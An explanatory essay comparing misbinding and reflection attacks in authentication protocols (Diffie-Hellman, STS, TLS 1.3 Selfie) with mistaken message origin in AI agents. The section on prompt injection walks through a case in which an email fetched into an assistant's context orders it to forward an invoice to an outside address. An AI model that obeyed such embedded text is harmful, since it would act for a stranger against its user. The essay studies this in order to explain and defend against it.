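# Mistaken message origin in authentication protocols and in the context windows of AI agents

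## What does it mean to know where a message came from?

In computer security, message authentication means checking who produced a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. Web browsers, bank cards and messaging apps all depend on it. It can fail even when no secret leaks. Two honest computers can agree on a key that no eavesdropper knows, while one of them misidentifies the other. A similar mistake has occurred in AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. An agent that reads a web page or an email for its user may follow an instruction written by a stranger as if the user had given it.

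In both cases, a principal is a person, organisation or program to which we can attribute a message or instruction. The origin of a text is the principal that produced it, regardless of what carried it afterwards.

### The attacker who owns the network

A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages between parties. Van Oorschot (2021), in *Computer Security and the Internet*, reserves the term "authentication protocol" for one that uses cryptography to verify who a party is, to set up a secret key with a party whose identity is assured, or to do both. Verifying identity is hard because neither party can see the other, and the bits they receive look alike whoever sent them.

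Engineers design protocols on the assumption that an attacker may control the network. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, assumes that the computers at the two ends are sound and that the attacker has almost complete control of everything between them. Such an attacker can read, remove, or change any packet, or inject a forged one that appears to come from a trusted machine. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) had already defined this attacker mathematically, and also made the attacker a legitimate user of the network, who can start conversations with other people and be contacted by them. The attacker can do anything except what requires a key they do not have.

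One of Dolev and Yao's examples shows why the legitimate account matters. By convention, Alice and Bob are honest parties and Mallory is the attacker. Alice encrypts a secret so that only Bob can read it, writes her name on the outside, and sends it. Bob decrypts it and acknowledges it by sending the same secret back, encrypted for whoever is named on the outside. Mallory intercepts Alice's message, replaces "Alice" with "Mallory", and passes it on. Bob follows the protocol and encrypts the secret for Mallory, who can read it without breaking any encryption.

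Dolev and Yao repair the protocol by putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part, next to the secret, and they prove that this version is secure in their model. Adding another layer of encryption to it makes it breakable again. The repair is a simple case of binding, a check that ties a message, key or action to a named principal so that anyone who changes the name gets caught.

### Tags, signatures and certificates

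*Cryptographic Building Blocks*, a chapter of van Oorschot's textbook, describes the two main tools for tying a message to its sender.

The first is the message authentication code, or MAC. Alice and Bob share a secret key k. Alice feeds her message m and the key into a public algorithm M, which produces a short tag, t = M_k(m), and she sends m and t to Bob. Bob runs the same computation on the message he received. If his result equals the tag, then nobody altered the message and whoever made the tag had the key. Because Bob also has the key, he can conclude that Alice wrote the message only because he knows that he did not write it himself. He cannot prove this to a judge, since he could have made the tag too.

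A digital signature removes that ambiguity by using two keys. Alice keeps a signing key private and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can check a signature but only Alice can produce a valid one, so Bob can prove to a third party that she signed the message. Neither tool by itself stops Mallory from recording a valid message and sending it again later, so protocols add a fresh value to each run, such as a random number.

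A valid signature proves that somebody with the matching private key signed the message, but Bob still needs to know whose key that is. If Mallory can get him to record her public key as Alice's, everything she signs will appear to come from Alice. The usual solution is a certificate, a small file containing a name and a public key, both signed by a third party called the certification authority. Before signing, the authority is supposed to confirm who the applicant is and that the applicant controls the private key, for instance by sending a challenge that only the holder of that key could answer. Bob then needs an authentic copy of only the authority's key to trust the keys of many people he has never met, provided the authority has checked them properly.

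### Agreeing on a secret in public

A MAC needs a shared key, which strangers do not have. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to create a shared key even if an eavesdropper reads every message they exchange.

The parties first publicly agree on a prime number p and a base g. In a toy example, p = 23 and g = 5. All arithmetic is then modulo 23, which means dividing by 23 and keeping only the remainder.

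- Alice picks a secret number, 6. She computes 5^6 = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8, and sends Bob the 8.
- Bob picks a secret number, 15. He computes 5^15, which leaves a remainder of 19, and sends Alice the 19.
- Alice raises Bob's 19 to her secret power, 6. The remainder is 2.
- Bob raises Alice's 8 to his secret power, 15. The remainder is 2.

They now share the number 2, which neither of them ever sent. This works because the order of the exponents doesn't matter, so (g^b)^a and (g^a)^b both equal g^(ab). An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, and to get the key she would have to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 or of 19. With a prime as small as 23, she can try them all in a few minutes. Real systems use primes of 2,048 bits or more, which is over 600 digits, and no published method lets an ordinary computer recover a well-chosen secret exponent at that size.

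So the exchange protects against someone who only listens but not against someone who interferes, because no name appears anywhere in it. Suppose Mallory sits between Alice and Bob and picks her own secret, 13, which gives the public value 21. She holds back the 8 and the 19 and sends 21 to both sides. Alice computes 18 as the key and Bob computes 7. Mallory can compute both, so she decrypts each message with one key, reads it, re-encrypts it with the other key and passes it on. Alice does share a secret key with exactly one other party, but she wrongly believes that party is Bob.

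Van Oorschot concludes that in general, without explicit assurance of the other party's identity, you may share a key with someone other than the person you believe. He adds that designers who build key exchange and identity checks separately and then combine them tend to regret it. Even signing the exchanged values may not be enough to prevent identity misbinding, in which two honest parties share a key that the attacker never learns, yet disagree about who shares it. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (Sethi, Peltonen and Aura, 2019) studies this problem in Bluetooth and similar systems.

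### What a language model receives

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, predicts the next one, appends it, and repeats. The sequence it reads before each prediction is its context window. The model has no other information except what training stored in its internal numbers.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, illustrate this with a chat in which a user asks Claude to check the day of the week. The user sees separate turns on the screen, but the model gets one continuous string containing the developer's instructions, the user's question, the date tool's output and Claude's own earlier words. If someone deletes a turn from the string, the model has no record that the exchange took place. A person can tell her own thoughts from another person's speech because the speech comes in through her ears, whereas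 a model gets its own words and everyone else's in the same string.

The application, meaning the ordinary software around the model, assembles this string. It also performs any actions, since a model by itself only produces text. When the output contains a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format (to fetch today's mail, for example), the application carries it out, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes an answer with no tool call. A system that runs this way is an agent.

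To give the string some structure, the application labels its parts by role. The common labels are system (the developer's instructions), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (results from outside). Many models have another for their private reasoning. Ye and colleagues trace how these labels developed through improvisation. In 2020, a model such as GPT-3 might respond to a sum with another sum, because it was continuing the text. People got answers by typing "User" and "Assistant" in front of the lines, as in a play script. With ChatGPT, in 2022, software began inserting special markers instead, which users could not change. The tool label came later, for the results of simple function calls, and is now used for nearly everything that reaches an agent from the outside world.

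Commercial providers guard these markers, so if a user types one into a chat box, the model generally receives it as ordinary characters. Developers also use the labels to rank text by authority, which is how far instructions from a given origin are entitled to direct what an agent does. They intend system text to outrank user text and user text to outrank tool text, and they intend the model to use tool text as information without following instructions in it.

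### Prompt injection

Models do not always follow the ranking. In a prompt injection, a model follows text as an instruction even though the text came from a source without authority.

Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3 is asked to translate a text containing a contrary instruction and follows that instruction instead. Willison traced this to the way developers were building products. They wrote a fixed instruction and appended the customer's input, so the model received a single string with no firm boundary between the two.

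Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old flaw in websites that use databases. A vulnerable program inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how models worked at the time.

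Prompt injection was reported a few months before it was named. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the firm reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May of that year. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Jon Cefalu with a report in the same month. In the early examples, the troublesome text came from the user. Agents widened the problem because they fetch pages and messages that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

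### One email, four questions

Consider an assistant that looks after a mailbox. The developer has given it a rule that only the owner of the mailbox may set it tasks. The owner asks for a summary of the day's mail. The assistant has already made notes on the first few messages when the application fetches the next one. It comes from a stranger, and among its ordinary sentences is one phrased as an order, which directs the reader to forward an invoice to an outside address. The context window now holds this:

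| Text | Role label | Origin | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule about who may set tasks | system | the developer | sets limits for everyone else |
| Request for a summary | user | the mailbox owner | may set tasks within the rule |
| Notes on earlier messages | assistant | the model | none beyond the owner's request |
| Email with the order in it | tool | the stranger | none |

People who ask whether such an email is "authentic" may be asking about the channel that delivered it, its origin, its integrity (whether anyone altered it on the way), or the writer's authority.

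Rescorla and Korver also use email to distinguish the security of a channel from the origin of a message. An encrypted connection between two mail servers protects a message in transit but not in a mailbox, and it generally authenticates the server rather than the person who wrote the message. Mail also travels in hops, so even if the first server checked who the sender was, the recipient cannot safely verify this. A signature on the message itself stays with it from end to end and identifies the actual sender.

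Checking a message's integrity is of little use without knowing its origin. A message that claims to be from Alice can arrive unaltered even though Mallory wrote it. Rescorla and Korver warn that people sometimes take authentication to imply authority. Authentication identifies a party, but what that party may do has to be decided separately. In their example, a company's web server trusts certificates from both the computing and accounting departments but gives the holders different access.

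The stranger's email arrived exactly as it was written. If the stranger had also signed it and attached a valid certificate, every check would succeed, because the stranger really did write it. But a signature wouldn't give the stranger the right to assign work to the assistant.

The application has labelled the email correctly too, but the tool label identifies only the channel, which is the mail tool. A reminder that the owner had mailed to herself would carry the same label. When the model computes its next output, the order to forward the invoice is a few dozen tokens in the same string as the owner's request. To determine whose sentence it is, the model can use the label and the way the sentence reads. Ye and colleagues use the term role confusion for cases where the two disagree and the model internally treats the text as belonging to a role other than the one on its label.

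## How can two honest parties share a key and disagree about who holds it?

Mallory could sit between Alice and Bob in the plain Diffie-Hellman exchange because no names appeared in it. An obvious repair is to have each party sign the numbers and attach a name. *SIGMA* (Krawczyk, 2003), a paper on the design of key exchanges, calls the result "badly authenticated DH" because it looks right but is flawed.

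### Three messages and two signatures

With the same toy numbers as before (the public 23 and 5, Alice's secret 6 and Bob's secret 15), the signed exchange runs like this:

1. Alice sends Bob 8.
2. Bob sends Alice 19, his name, and his signature on the pair (8, 19).
3. Alice sends Bob her name and her signature on the pair (19, 8).

Each finds the other's verification key in a certificate, checks the signature and computes the shared key, which is 2. They sign each other's number as well as their own so that Mallory can't reuse a signature she recorded in an earlier run.

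This does stop Mallory's earlier attack, in which she gave both sides her own number, 21. Alice would now accept 21 as Bob's number only if it came with his signature on (8, 21), and Bob never signs that pair.

Diffie, Van Oorschot and Wiener (1992), in *Authentication and authenticated key exchanges*, found that Mallory can also let the first two messages through unchanged and replace the third with her own name and her own signature on (19, 8). She can sign both numbers because they crossed the network in the open, and she doesn't need to know the secret exponent behind the 8 to do so. Bob checks the signature against Mallory's genuine certificate, and it passes. He then combines the 8 with his secret 15 and gets 2.

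| Party | Has the key? | Belief at the end | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes, it is 2 | she shares the key with Bob | yes |
| Bob | yes, it is 2 | he shares the key with Mallory | no, he shares it with Alice |
| Mallory | no | Alice and Bob share a key | yes |

(The last row assumes a prime of realistic size, not 23.)

### A payment for the wrong account

Krawczyk retells an example from the 1992 paper to show the harm. Suppose Bob is a bank where Alice and Mallory both have accounts. After the key exchange, Alice sends the bank an electronic cheque, encrypted and authenticated under the new key. The bank decrypts the cheque and verifies it without error. But the bank has the key on record as Mallory's, so it credits the money to Mallory, even though Mallory has neither read nor altered the cheque.

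The story works only if the cheque itself doesn't identify the payer. *Method for preventing key share attacks* (2001), a patent document that tells a similar story with the bank starting the exchange, explicitly assumes that the deposit message contains no further authentication, perhaps to save bandwidth. It also argues that this assumption is realistic in just those protocols that seem most thorough, where the key exchange already confirms that both sides hold the key and further checks seem unnecessary. If the exchange lacks that confirmation, a careful designer adds a confirmation step afterwards, and a proper one would expose the attack.

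### The key is secret and the records disagree

Krawczyk gives three basic requirements for a key exchange. Two of these are authentication and secrecy. Authentication means that each party can verify the other's identity. Secrecy means that when two honest parties establish a key, no third party learns anything about it, not even enough to tell it from a random number.

The remaining requirement, consistency, is that two honest parties who establish a common key must agree on who holds it. So if Alice and Bob both establish a key K and Alice believes her peer is Bob, then Bob must believe his peer is Alice, and vice versa. The attack violates consistency because Alice and Bob both establish the key 2, but Alice believes her peer is Bob while Bob believes his peer is Mallory. Secrecy still holds, since Mallory has learned nothing about the key.

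Krawczyk remarks that people often overlook consistency. It is easy to overlook because, as Sethi and colleagues point out, one could argue that nobody authenticated anyone wrongly. Alice correctly identified Bob and, more controversially, Bob correctly identified Mallory. Mallory did sign the message Bob received, and she may offer any number as her share, including one she copied from Alice.

Researchers disagree about whether the attack violates key authentication, the assurance that only a specifically identified party could have the key. By the patent document's definition it doesn't, because the assurance applies only when the identified party is honest, and Mallory isn't. Chen and Tang (2008), in *Bilateral Unknown Key-Share Attacks in Key Agreement Protocols*, count it as a failure of key authentication because the bank shares the key with Alice but has accepted it as shared with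 Mallory. The consistency requirement avoids this dispute because we can test it by comparing the two honest parties' records, regardless of whether Mallory is honest. Jackson, Cremers and colleagues (2019), in *Seems Legit*, call essentially the same property "identity agreement". Under it, if two honest parties end up with the same key, each must have the other on record as its peer.

### The first repair

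Diffie and his co-authors proposed their own repair, the station-to-station (STS) protocol. Each party encrypts its signature under the new shared key before sending it. In the third message, Bob now expects a name and an encrypted signature on (19, 8). Mallory can still sign the two numbers, but she can't encrypt her signature under a key she doesn't have.

Krawczyk shows that Mallory can get around this if she manages to register Alice's public key under her own name and get a certificate for it. When Alice sends the third message, Mallory replaces Alice's name and certificate with her own and leaves the encrypted signature alone. Bob decrypts the signature and checks it with the key in Mallory's certificate. That key is Alice's, so the signature passes, and Bob records the session as Mallory's. Mallory can't sign with Alice's key, but the attack doesn't require her to. According to the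 patent document, she can mislead Alice in the same way by registering Bob's key.

Encrypting the name along with the signature doesn't necessarily help either. Some ciphers combine each bit of the message with one secret bit, so flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted message. Mallory knows the encrypted name is Alice's, so she can work out which bits to flip to change it to her own without decrypting anything.

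A certification authority can block this attack by making every applicant prove that they have the private key. But Krawczyk notes that some systems have no such check, for instance where people pass keys to one another directly. *ASICS* (Boyd, Cremers and colleagues, 2015) reports that authorities that follow best practice may ask the applicant to sign the certificate request with the private key, but that the guidelines of the industry's own body, the CA/Browser Forum, did not mention even this basic test. Most mathematical models of key exchange leave the authority out and in effect assume that perfect keys are made and delivered to the right people. A protocol can therefore be proved secure in such a model and still be open to an attacker who registers somebody else's key.

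### A key made to fit a signature

The 1992 paper also mentions a version of STS that uses a MAC instead of encryption, for cases where rules such as export controls make strong encryption impractical. In the third message, Alice then sends her name, her signature b on the two numbers, and the tag M_K(b), computed with the shared key K. An attacker who has registered Alice's public key can defeat this version in the same way, even though a MAC is better suited than encryption to proving that someone has a key.

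The MAC version can fail even when the authority tests that each applicant has the private key. Simon Blake-Wilson and Alfred Menezes published this attack in 1999, and Krawczyk describes how it works. Alice's signature is no longer encrypted, so Mallory can read it when she stops the third message. She then constructs a new key pair so that Alice's signature on those two numbers is also valid under Mallory's new public key. Because she made the pair, she has the private key and can pass the authority's test. She gets her certificate while Bob is still waiting, substitutes it for Alice's, and forwards the signature and the tag unchanged, and both pass Bob's checks.

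One signature can be valid under two different keys. In RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the signer reduces the message to a number h and computes the signature as s = h^d mod n, where d is the private exponent and n is the product of two primes. Mallory knows h and s, and she needs an n and a d of her own that satisfy the same equation. Finding an unknown exponent is normally as infeasible as breaking Diffie-Hellman, but Mallory chooses n, so she can pick primes that make the problem easy. She must also be able to choose her own public exponent, the number in the verification key that others use to check her signatures.

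None of this breaks RSA under the standard definition of a secure signature. That definition rules out forging Alice's signature on a new message, but it allows an existing signature to be valid under another key as well. Jackson and colleagues list which common schemes allow this. Two standard forms of RSA do, and so does DSA, an older government standard. Ed25519, a newer scheme, doesn't. ECDSA, a scheme based on elliptic curves, allows it only if each signature can specify its own base point (the counterpart of g) instead of everyone using the same fixed one.

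Krawczyk concedes that it is debatable whether the attack is fully practical, since Mallory must obtain a certificate in the middle of a run. According to the patent document, this is plausible where delays are normal and the certification authority operates online. An early draft of ACME, a protocol for issuing web certificates automatically, was vulnerable to a related attack. Jackson and colleagues report that the attack would have let someone obtain a certificate for any website that used the certification authority Let's Encrypt.

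Automated tools had missed the problem too. One tool, Tamarin, searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that there are none. In its usual model of signatures, each signature was valid under only one key. Jackson and colleagues added an equation to allow for a second key, and Tamarin immediately found the attack on the MAC version of STS, even though the authority in their model verified ownership of every key.

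The tools have also been limited by arithmetic they couldn't represent. Boyd and colleagues describe an attack by Burton Kaliski on early versions of MQV, another Diffie-Hellman protocol, in which the attacker again registers a new key during the run. MQV multiplies Diffie-Hellman values together, which the leading tools couldn't handle. Giampietro, Sasse and Basin (2026), in *Beyond the Finite Variant Property*, extended Tamarin to cover this, and the extended tool found known attacks on MQV within minutes.

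Another attempt at a repair put the shared key itself among the things that each party signs. This was the core of Photuris, an early proposal for securing internet traffic. Mallory doesn't know the key, so it would seem that she can't sign it. But anyone who has Alice's RSA verification key can run her signature backwards and recover h, the number that she signed. Mallory then signs h under her own name. She needs no favours from the certification authority, since her own properly registered key will do. Krawczyk presented this attack to the internet standards group working on Photuris in 1995. (Photuris could also encrypt the identities, and that stops this simple form of the attack, though Krawczyk knew of no proof that the encrypted version was secure.)

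According to Krawczyk, the MAC on the signature in STS proves that somebody knows the session key, but not who. The protocols he prefers add a name. In the ISO protocol, the signature covers the recipient's name, and in his own SIGMA, the MAC covers the sender's name.

### When both parties are wrong

In all the attacks so far, one of the two honest parties correctly identifies the other. Chen and Tang describe a two-sided variant in which neither does. It needs two dishonest participants, Carol and Dave (or one playing both roles). Alice wants to set up a key with Carol, and Bob is setting one up with Dave. They use a modified version of STS, in which each signature covers the two numbers and the name of the intended recipient.

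1. Alice sends 8 to Carol. Carol hands it to Dave, who sends it to Bob as his own.
2. Bob replies to Dave with 19 and a signature on 19, 8 and "Dave". Dave passes the 19 to Carol, who sends it to Alice with her own signature on 19, 8 and "Alice".
3. Alice sends Carol a signature on 8, 19 and "Carol". Dave sends Bob a signature on 8, 19 and "Bob".

Every signature here is genuine and names the right recipient. Alice and Bob both compute the key 2. Alice believes she shares it with Carol, and Bob believes he shares it with Dave, but neither Carol nor Dave can compute it.

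Chen and Tang found the same weakness in a set of protocols that Victor Shoup had designed and proved secure, and in a version of another protocol called Oakley. They conclude that including the participants' identities may be enough to stop the one-sided attack but not the two-sided one. But they don't say that the designers failed. An attack counts against a protocol only if it violates one of the protocol's goals, and none of these protocols was meant to prevent two-sided misbinding.

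Chen and Tang's example of harm involves an online purchase. Alice is a customer, Bob is an honest seller, Carol poses as a seller and Dave poses as a customer. Alice and Bob don't know that they share a key with each other, and they use it to negotiate a product and a price. Alice then encrypts her payment for Carol, and Bob sends the goods to Dave's address. Chen and Tang don't explain why Bob would ship the goods before being paid, so the example is weaker than the one about the bank.

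### Does it matter if no secret leaks?

*Security Analysis of the Consumer Remote SIM Provisioning Protocol* (2022) examines the deployed protocol through which a phone's built-in SIM chip downloads an operator's profile. It finds misbinding in both directions when the connection lacks TLS, the usual encryption for internet traffic. It treats the consequences in one direction as relatively mild because misbinding doesn't generally leak secrets. In the other, the damage is limited because the server later checks that the same chip signed two of the messages, which exposes the attack. The analysis still recommends that the messages identify the server more explicitly.

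Mallory also has to be a legitimate participant with her own certificate. Sethi and colleagues accept that a closed system could sometimes tolerate attacks by insiders. But almost anyone can join on the internet, so some insiders will always be malicious.

Whether a wrong name does harm depends on what the recipient uses it for. *Two Facets of Authentication* (Abadi, 1998) distinguishes two uses, assigning responsibility and assigning credit. A file server that receives a request to delete a file uses the sender's name to decide whether to allow the deletion and whom to hold responsible. The organizer of a contest with a prize for factoring a large number uses the name to decide who gets the credit. Misbinding puts Mallory's name on Alice's messages. On the file server, this mostly hurts Mallory, because Alice's requests run with Mallory's permissions and may damage Mallory's files. In the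 contest, Mallory wins Alice's prize. The bank also uses the name to assign credit for the deposit, so Mallory profits from the attack.

The file server isn't entirely safe, though. In a variation that Abadi describes for another key exchange, Alice saves a document without stating whose it is. The server attributes the session to Mallory and stores the document among Mallory's files. Mallory later logs in as usual and reads it, without ever learning Alice's key. So the premise that no secret leaks holds for the key exchange but may not hold for the system that relies on it.

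Bob may also use the shared key to encrypt a message meant only for Mallory. Alice can decrypt it, and she will assume that he meant it for her.

Abadi advises including the source's name in any message for which someone expects credit. A cheque that named Alice as the payer would have reached the right account even if the bank was wrong about who held the key. Abadi describes two views on whether the key exchange itself needs to prevent misbinding. The first, which he attributes roughly to Butler Lampson, is that it doesn't, because two parties with a secure channel can easily send a name over it whenever credit matters. The other, which he attributes roughly to Krawczyk, is that the stronger guarantee is prudent because people apply protocols carelessly and in ways the designers didn't foresee. Abadi thought in 1998 that the second view might be prevailing, and in 2019 Sethi and colleagues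 described resistance to misbinding as a critical requirement for key exchange on the internet.

The history of STS supports Krawczyk's caution. Abadi, who had thought about credit more carefully than most, judged STS suitable for assigning it in the same paper, but Blake-Wilson and Menezes published their attack on the MAC version the following year.

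## How can a party mistake its own message for someone else's?

In the misbinding attacks, Mallory had to be a legitimate participant because she put her own name on someone else's message. She doesn't have to be one in a reflection attack, where she sends Alice's own messages back to her and Alice accepts them as coming from Bob.

### Answering your own challenge

Suppose Alice and Bob share a secret key k, and Alice wants to check that she is talking to Bob. She sends a fresh random number N, called a challenge. Bob computes the MAC tag M_k(N) and sends it back, and Alice compares it with the tag she computes herself. The attacker, Mallory, doesn't have k, so she can't compute the tag for a number that nobody has used before.

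But Alice also answers challenges, since Bob may want to check that she is there. Mallory can exploit this:

1. Alice sends the challenge N to Bob. Mallory intercepts it, so Bob never receives it.
2. Mallory opens a second session with Alice, pretending to be Bob, and sends N as her own challenge.
3. Alice follows the protocol and replies with M_k(N).
4. Mallory sends this tag back to Alice in the first session.

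The tag is correct, so Alice concludes that Bob has answered, though Bob may be switched off.

The attack depends on the key being symmetric. Both parties use the same key, so a tag from Alice looks like a tag from Bob. With digital signatures, Alice would check the reply against Bob's verification key, and her own signature would fail. The attack also requires that Alice use the key both to set challenges and to answer them, and that the reply not show who made it or in which role.

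A MAC identifies its sender only by elimination, and Alice wrongly rules herself out because she made the tag in another session.

Anderson (2020), in the *Protocols* chapter of *Security Engineering*, describes a military version. Air forces use radio systems that challenge approaching aircraft, and friendly aircraft reply by encrypting the challenge under a shared key. Suppose fighters can both send and answer challenges. When a fighter challenges an enemy bomber, the bomber can send the same challenge to the fighter's wingman, get a correct reply and pass it on as its own. Anderson's fix is to include the responder's name in the encrypted reply. The fighter can then reject the relayed reply because it contains the wingman's callsign instead of the bomber's.

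Anderson also works out how little the reply proves without a name. Light travels about 3,700 miles in 20 milliseconds, so a correct reply within that time shows that someone with the key is within about 2,000 miles. It shows that this is someone else only if the fighter can rule out its own equipment. He therefore adds that you must be able to remember or recognise your own messages. (A language model can make the reverse mistake and treat outside text as its own reasoning.)

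### The Selfie attack

In 2019, *Selfie*, by Drucker and Gueron, showed that one option in TLS 1.3 was open to reflection. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, had released this version of TLS in 2018, when reflection was already well known. Researchers had analysed it more thoroughly than any earlier version and had proved many of its security properties during its design.

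A TLS server usually proves its identity with a certificate. TLS can instead use a pre-shared key, or PSK, that both sides already have, which saves bandwidth and time. Some PSKs come from an earlier TLS session between the same two parties. Others are external, meaning someone distributed them another way, for instance by typing them into both devices. The attack concerns external PSKs in networks where every node can act as a client and a server at once, as proxy servers and peer-to-peer programs do.

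Alice's client sends Bob an opening message that identifies the PSK. Mallory redirects it to Alice's own machine, where the server program has the same key and responds as it would to Bob. Mallory passes the response to the client, which successfully verifies it with the PSK. Mallory redirects the remaining messages in the same way. At the end, the client has recorded a session with Bob, but the other end is the server on its own machine. Mallory has only redirected packets. She doesn't know the PSK and can't read the session.

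Drucker and Gueron demonstrated this with OpenSSL, an implementation of TLS, on a virtual network inside one desktop computer. The network had two hosts with the same PSK and a switch between them. When the switch forwarded packets normally, the first host set up a session with the second. When the switch sent the first host's packets back to it, that host set up a session with itself. The attack worked whether or not the PSK was combined with a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange. The flaw is in the protocol, not in OpenSSL's code, but they couldn't repeat the attack with BoringSSL, another implementation, because it doesn't offer PSKs without certificates.

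According to Drucker and Gueron, the flaw arises because TLS doesn't require every message to authenticate the client and the server explicitly. With a PSK, the authentication is implicit, meaning that if a message passes the check, its sender must have the key. Alice's own server also has the key, so the message could have come from it.

TLS 1.3 has one defence against reflection. Under its current specification, *RFC 9846* (Rescorla, 2026), the client and the server encrypt their traffic with different keys, so Mallory can't send a client's message back to it in the same session and pass it off as the server's. This doesn't stop the Selfie attack, because Alice's machine runs both ends of the session and derives both keys.

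### Why the proofs had not excluded it

A security proof covers only the situations in its model. According to *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer* (Bhandary, Zieglar and Nicholas, 2021), Drucker and Gueron found that the proofs ignored external PSKs. This matters because a PSK from an earlier session is tied to the roles in that session, where one party was the server and issued the key's identifier, and the other was the client. When an administrator has typed a key into two machines, nothing similar determines which is the server and which is the client.

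Nadim Kobeissi, who co-wrote one of the analyses, explained in *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019) how his team had missed the attack. They had used two kinds of model. In the symbolic one, which treats cryptography as perfect and searches for bad sequences of messages, authentication counted as correct if the PSK connected parties who were entitled to it. A client that authenticated itself to itself met that condition. In the computational one, which supports proofs closer to those cryptographers write by hand, each PSK belonged to one client and one server. Kobeissi acknowledged that this assumption inadvertently added a protection that the specification lacked.

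The symbolic model allowed the attack but didn't define it as a failure, while the computational model made it impossible. Drucker and Gueron responded with an extended model in which they state the additional assumptions TLS needs, which change the security claims for external pre-shared keys (PSKs).

Bhandary and colleagues then used the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer (CPSA) to find Selfie. Many protocol tools check a property that the analyst has written down, while CPSA tries to list every essentially different way a protocol can run under given assumptions, and the analyst inspects the resulting diagrams. In the talk *Searching for Selfie Attack in TLS 1.3 with CPSA*, Bhandary (2021) suggests that users of other tools may have missed the attack because they weren't looking for it. But her team was looking for it, so their result shows that CPSA can expose the attack, not that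 an analyst would have noticed it in 2018.

The team also used CPSA to verify two mitigations. They ruled out another candidate, post-handshake authentication, in which the server asks the client for a certificate once the session is running. This option is vulnerable to a known impersonation attack if a whole network uses one PSK.

### How serious is it?

Kobeissi accepts that Selfie is a valid attack and that the TLS working group should have caught it. But he argues that it has very little practical impact, because clients hardly ever exchange useful messages with themselves. He expects the application would most likely treat the reflected data as corrupt and the session would fail. This is plausible for a web browser, which does not also run a web server, but less obvious for the peer-to-peer networks that Drucker and Gueron describe, where each node's server is built to handle the requests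 that its own client sends.

He also defends the verification work. The researchers were trying to rule out attacks that had seriously damaged earlier versions, such as Logjam, which exploited weak Diffie-Hellman parameters. They stated which uses of the protocol they had modelled, and none of them claimed to exclude an attack like Selfie. He suggests their work may be why the remaining attacks are confined to such unusual cases.

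Participants on the IETF's TLS mailing list discussed the attack in September and October 2019. Mohit Sethi, lead author of the study of misbinding in Bluetooth, wrote that it matters only where parties use the same PSK for incoming and outgoing connections, which he called "rather rare". He added that people use TLS, and sometimes misuse it, in many places. John Mattsson had seen live systems in which two nodes accidentally opened connections to each other at the same time, so some nodes play both roles, but his observation doesn't show how many of them use a single external PSK.

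Mattsson also thought the attack was much older than the paper, and pointed to lecture notes from 2009 describing a very similar one. Feng Hao agreed that reflection was old but classed Selfie as a variant of the unknown key-share attack. In this variant, Mallory uses another instance of the same user to confuse that user. Hao had reported it in the HMQV protocol in 2010 and, with a co-author, in the password-based protocol SPEKE in 2014. The proofs for HMQV hadn't revealed it because they didn't cover multiple sessions.

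In the IETF's *Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS*, Housley, Hoyland and colleagues (2022) classify Selfie as Hao does. They describe a group whose members all have the same PSK. Alice tries to reach Bob, but Mallory redirects her messages to Carol, another honest member, so Alice connects to Carol but records her peer as Bob. Housley and colleagues call this a form of identity misbinding, and Selfie is the special case in which Mallory redirects the messages to Alice herself. Mallory doesn't need to belong to the group. Sethi first wrote that Selfie requires a malicious party who has the key, but the text he then proposed to the IETF attributes it to a non-member.

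People also disagree about whether to blame the protocol or its users. Drucker and Gueron call Selfie a vulnerability in TLS 1.3. In the IETF standard *Importing External Pre-Shared Keys (PSKs) for TLS 1.3*, Benjamin and Wood (2022) call it a misuse of PSKs, each of which is assumed to be known to only one client and one server. But they also call that assumption implicit, so it is hard to blame an administrator for violating it.

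### Repairs

The guidance now explicitly requires an application to restrict each PSK to one node acting as client and one acting as server, unless it takes other precautions. Two machines that both start connections therefore need two keys, one for each direction. When Mallory sends Alice's opening message back to her, Alice's server rejects the key that message refers to, because the key is only for sessions in which Bob is the server.

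This requires many keys in large networks. A thousand devices form 499,500 pairs, so they would need 999,000 keys if every device could open a connection to every other. Drucker and Gueron also recommended forbidding the use of one PSK by more than one client and one server, but Kobeissi doubted that anyone could enforce this in practice.

Benjamin and Wood's standard allows a group to keep one external key k by deriving a separate key for each connection:

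k' = F(k, H(x))

Here the function F derives keys, H is a hash function that reduces its input to a short fingerprint, and x is a record that includes the name of the external key, the TLS version and a context string. The context string can identify the client and the server. If Alice's client uses "client Alice, server Bob" and Alice's server uses a string that names Alice as the server, they derive different keys and the session fails.

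The identifiers help only if the endpoints check them. The context string travels unencrypted in the opening message, so a server that copied it from there without checking it would derive the same key as the client, and the attack would succeed. When Sethi wrote to the mailing list that a check was needed, Christopher Wood, a co-author of the standard, replied that this seemed implicit in the draft and asked him to propose clearer wording. Sethi proposed that when only two endpoints share a key, each should confirm that the other's identifier isn't one of its own. Neither has to know who the other is, and a 32-byte random number will do as an identifier. Larger groups need a stricter check, in which each endpoint knows the identifier of the party it wants to reach and compares it with the one in the context string.

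| Repair | Stops Selfie? | Stops redirection to another member? | Stops impersonation by another member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject your own identifier | yes | no | no |
| Require the expected peer's identifier | yes | yes | no |
| A separate key for each pair and direction | yes | yes | yes |

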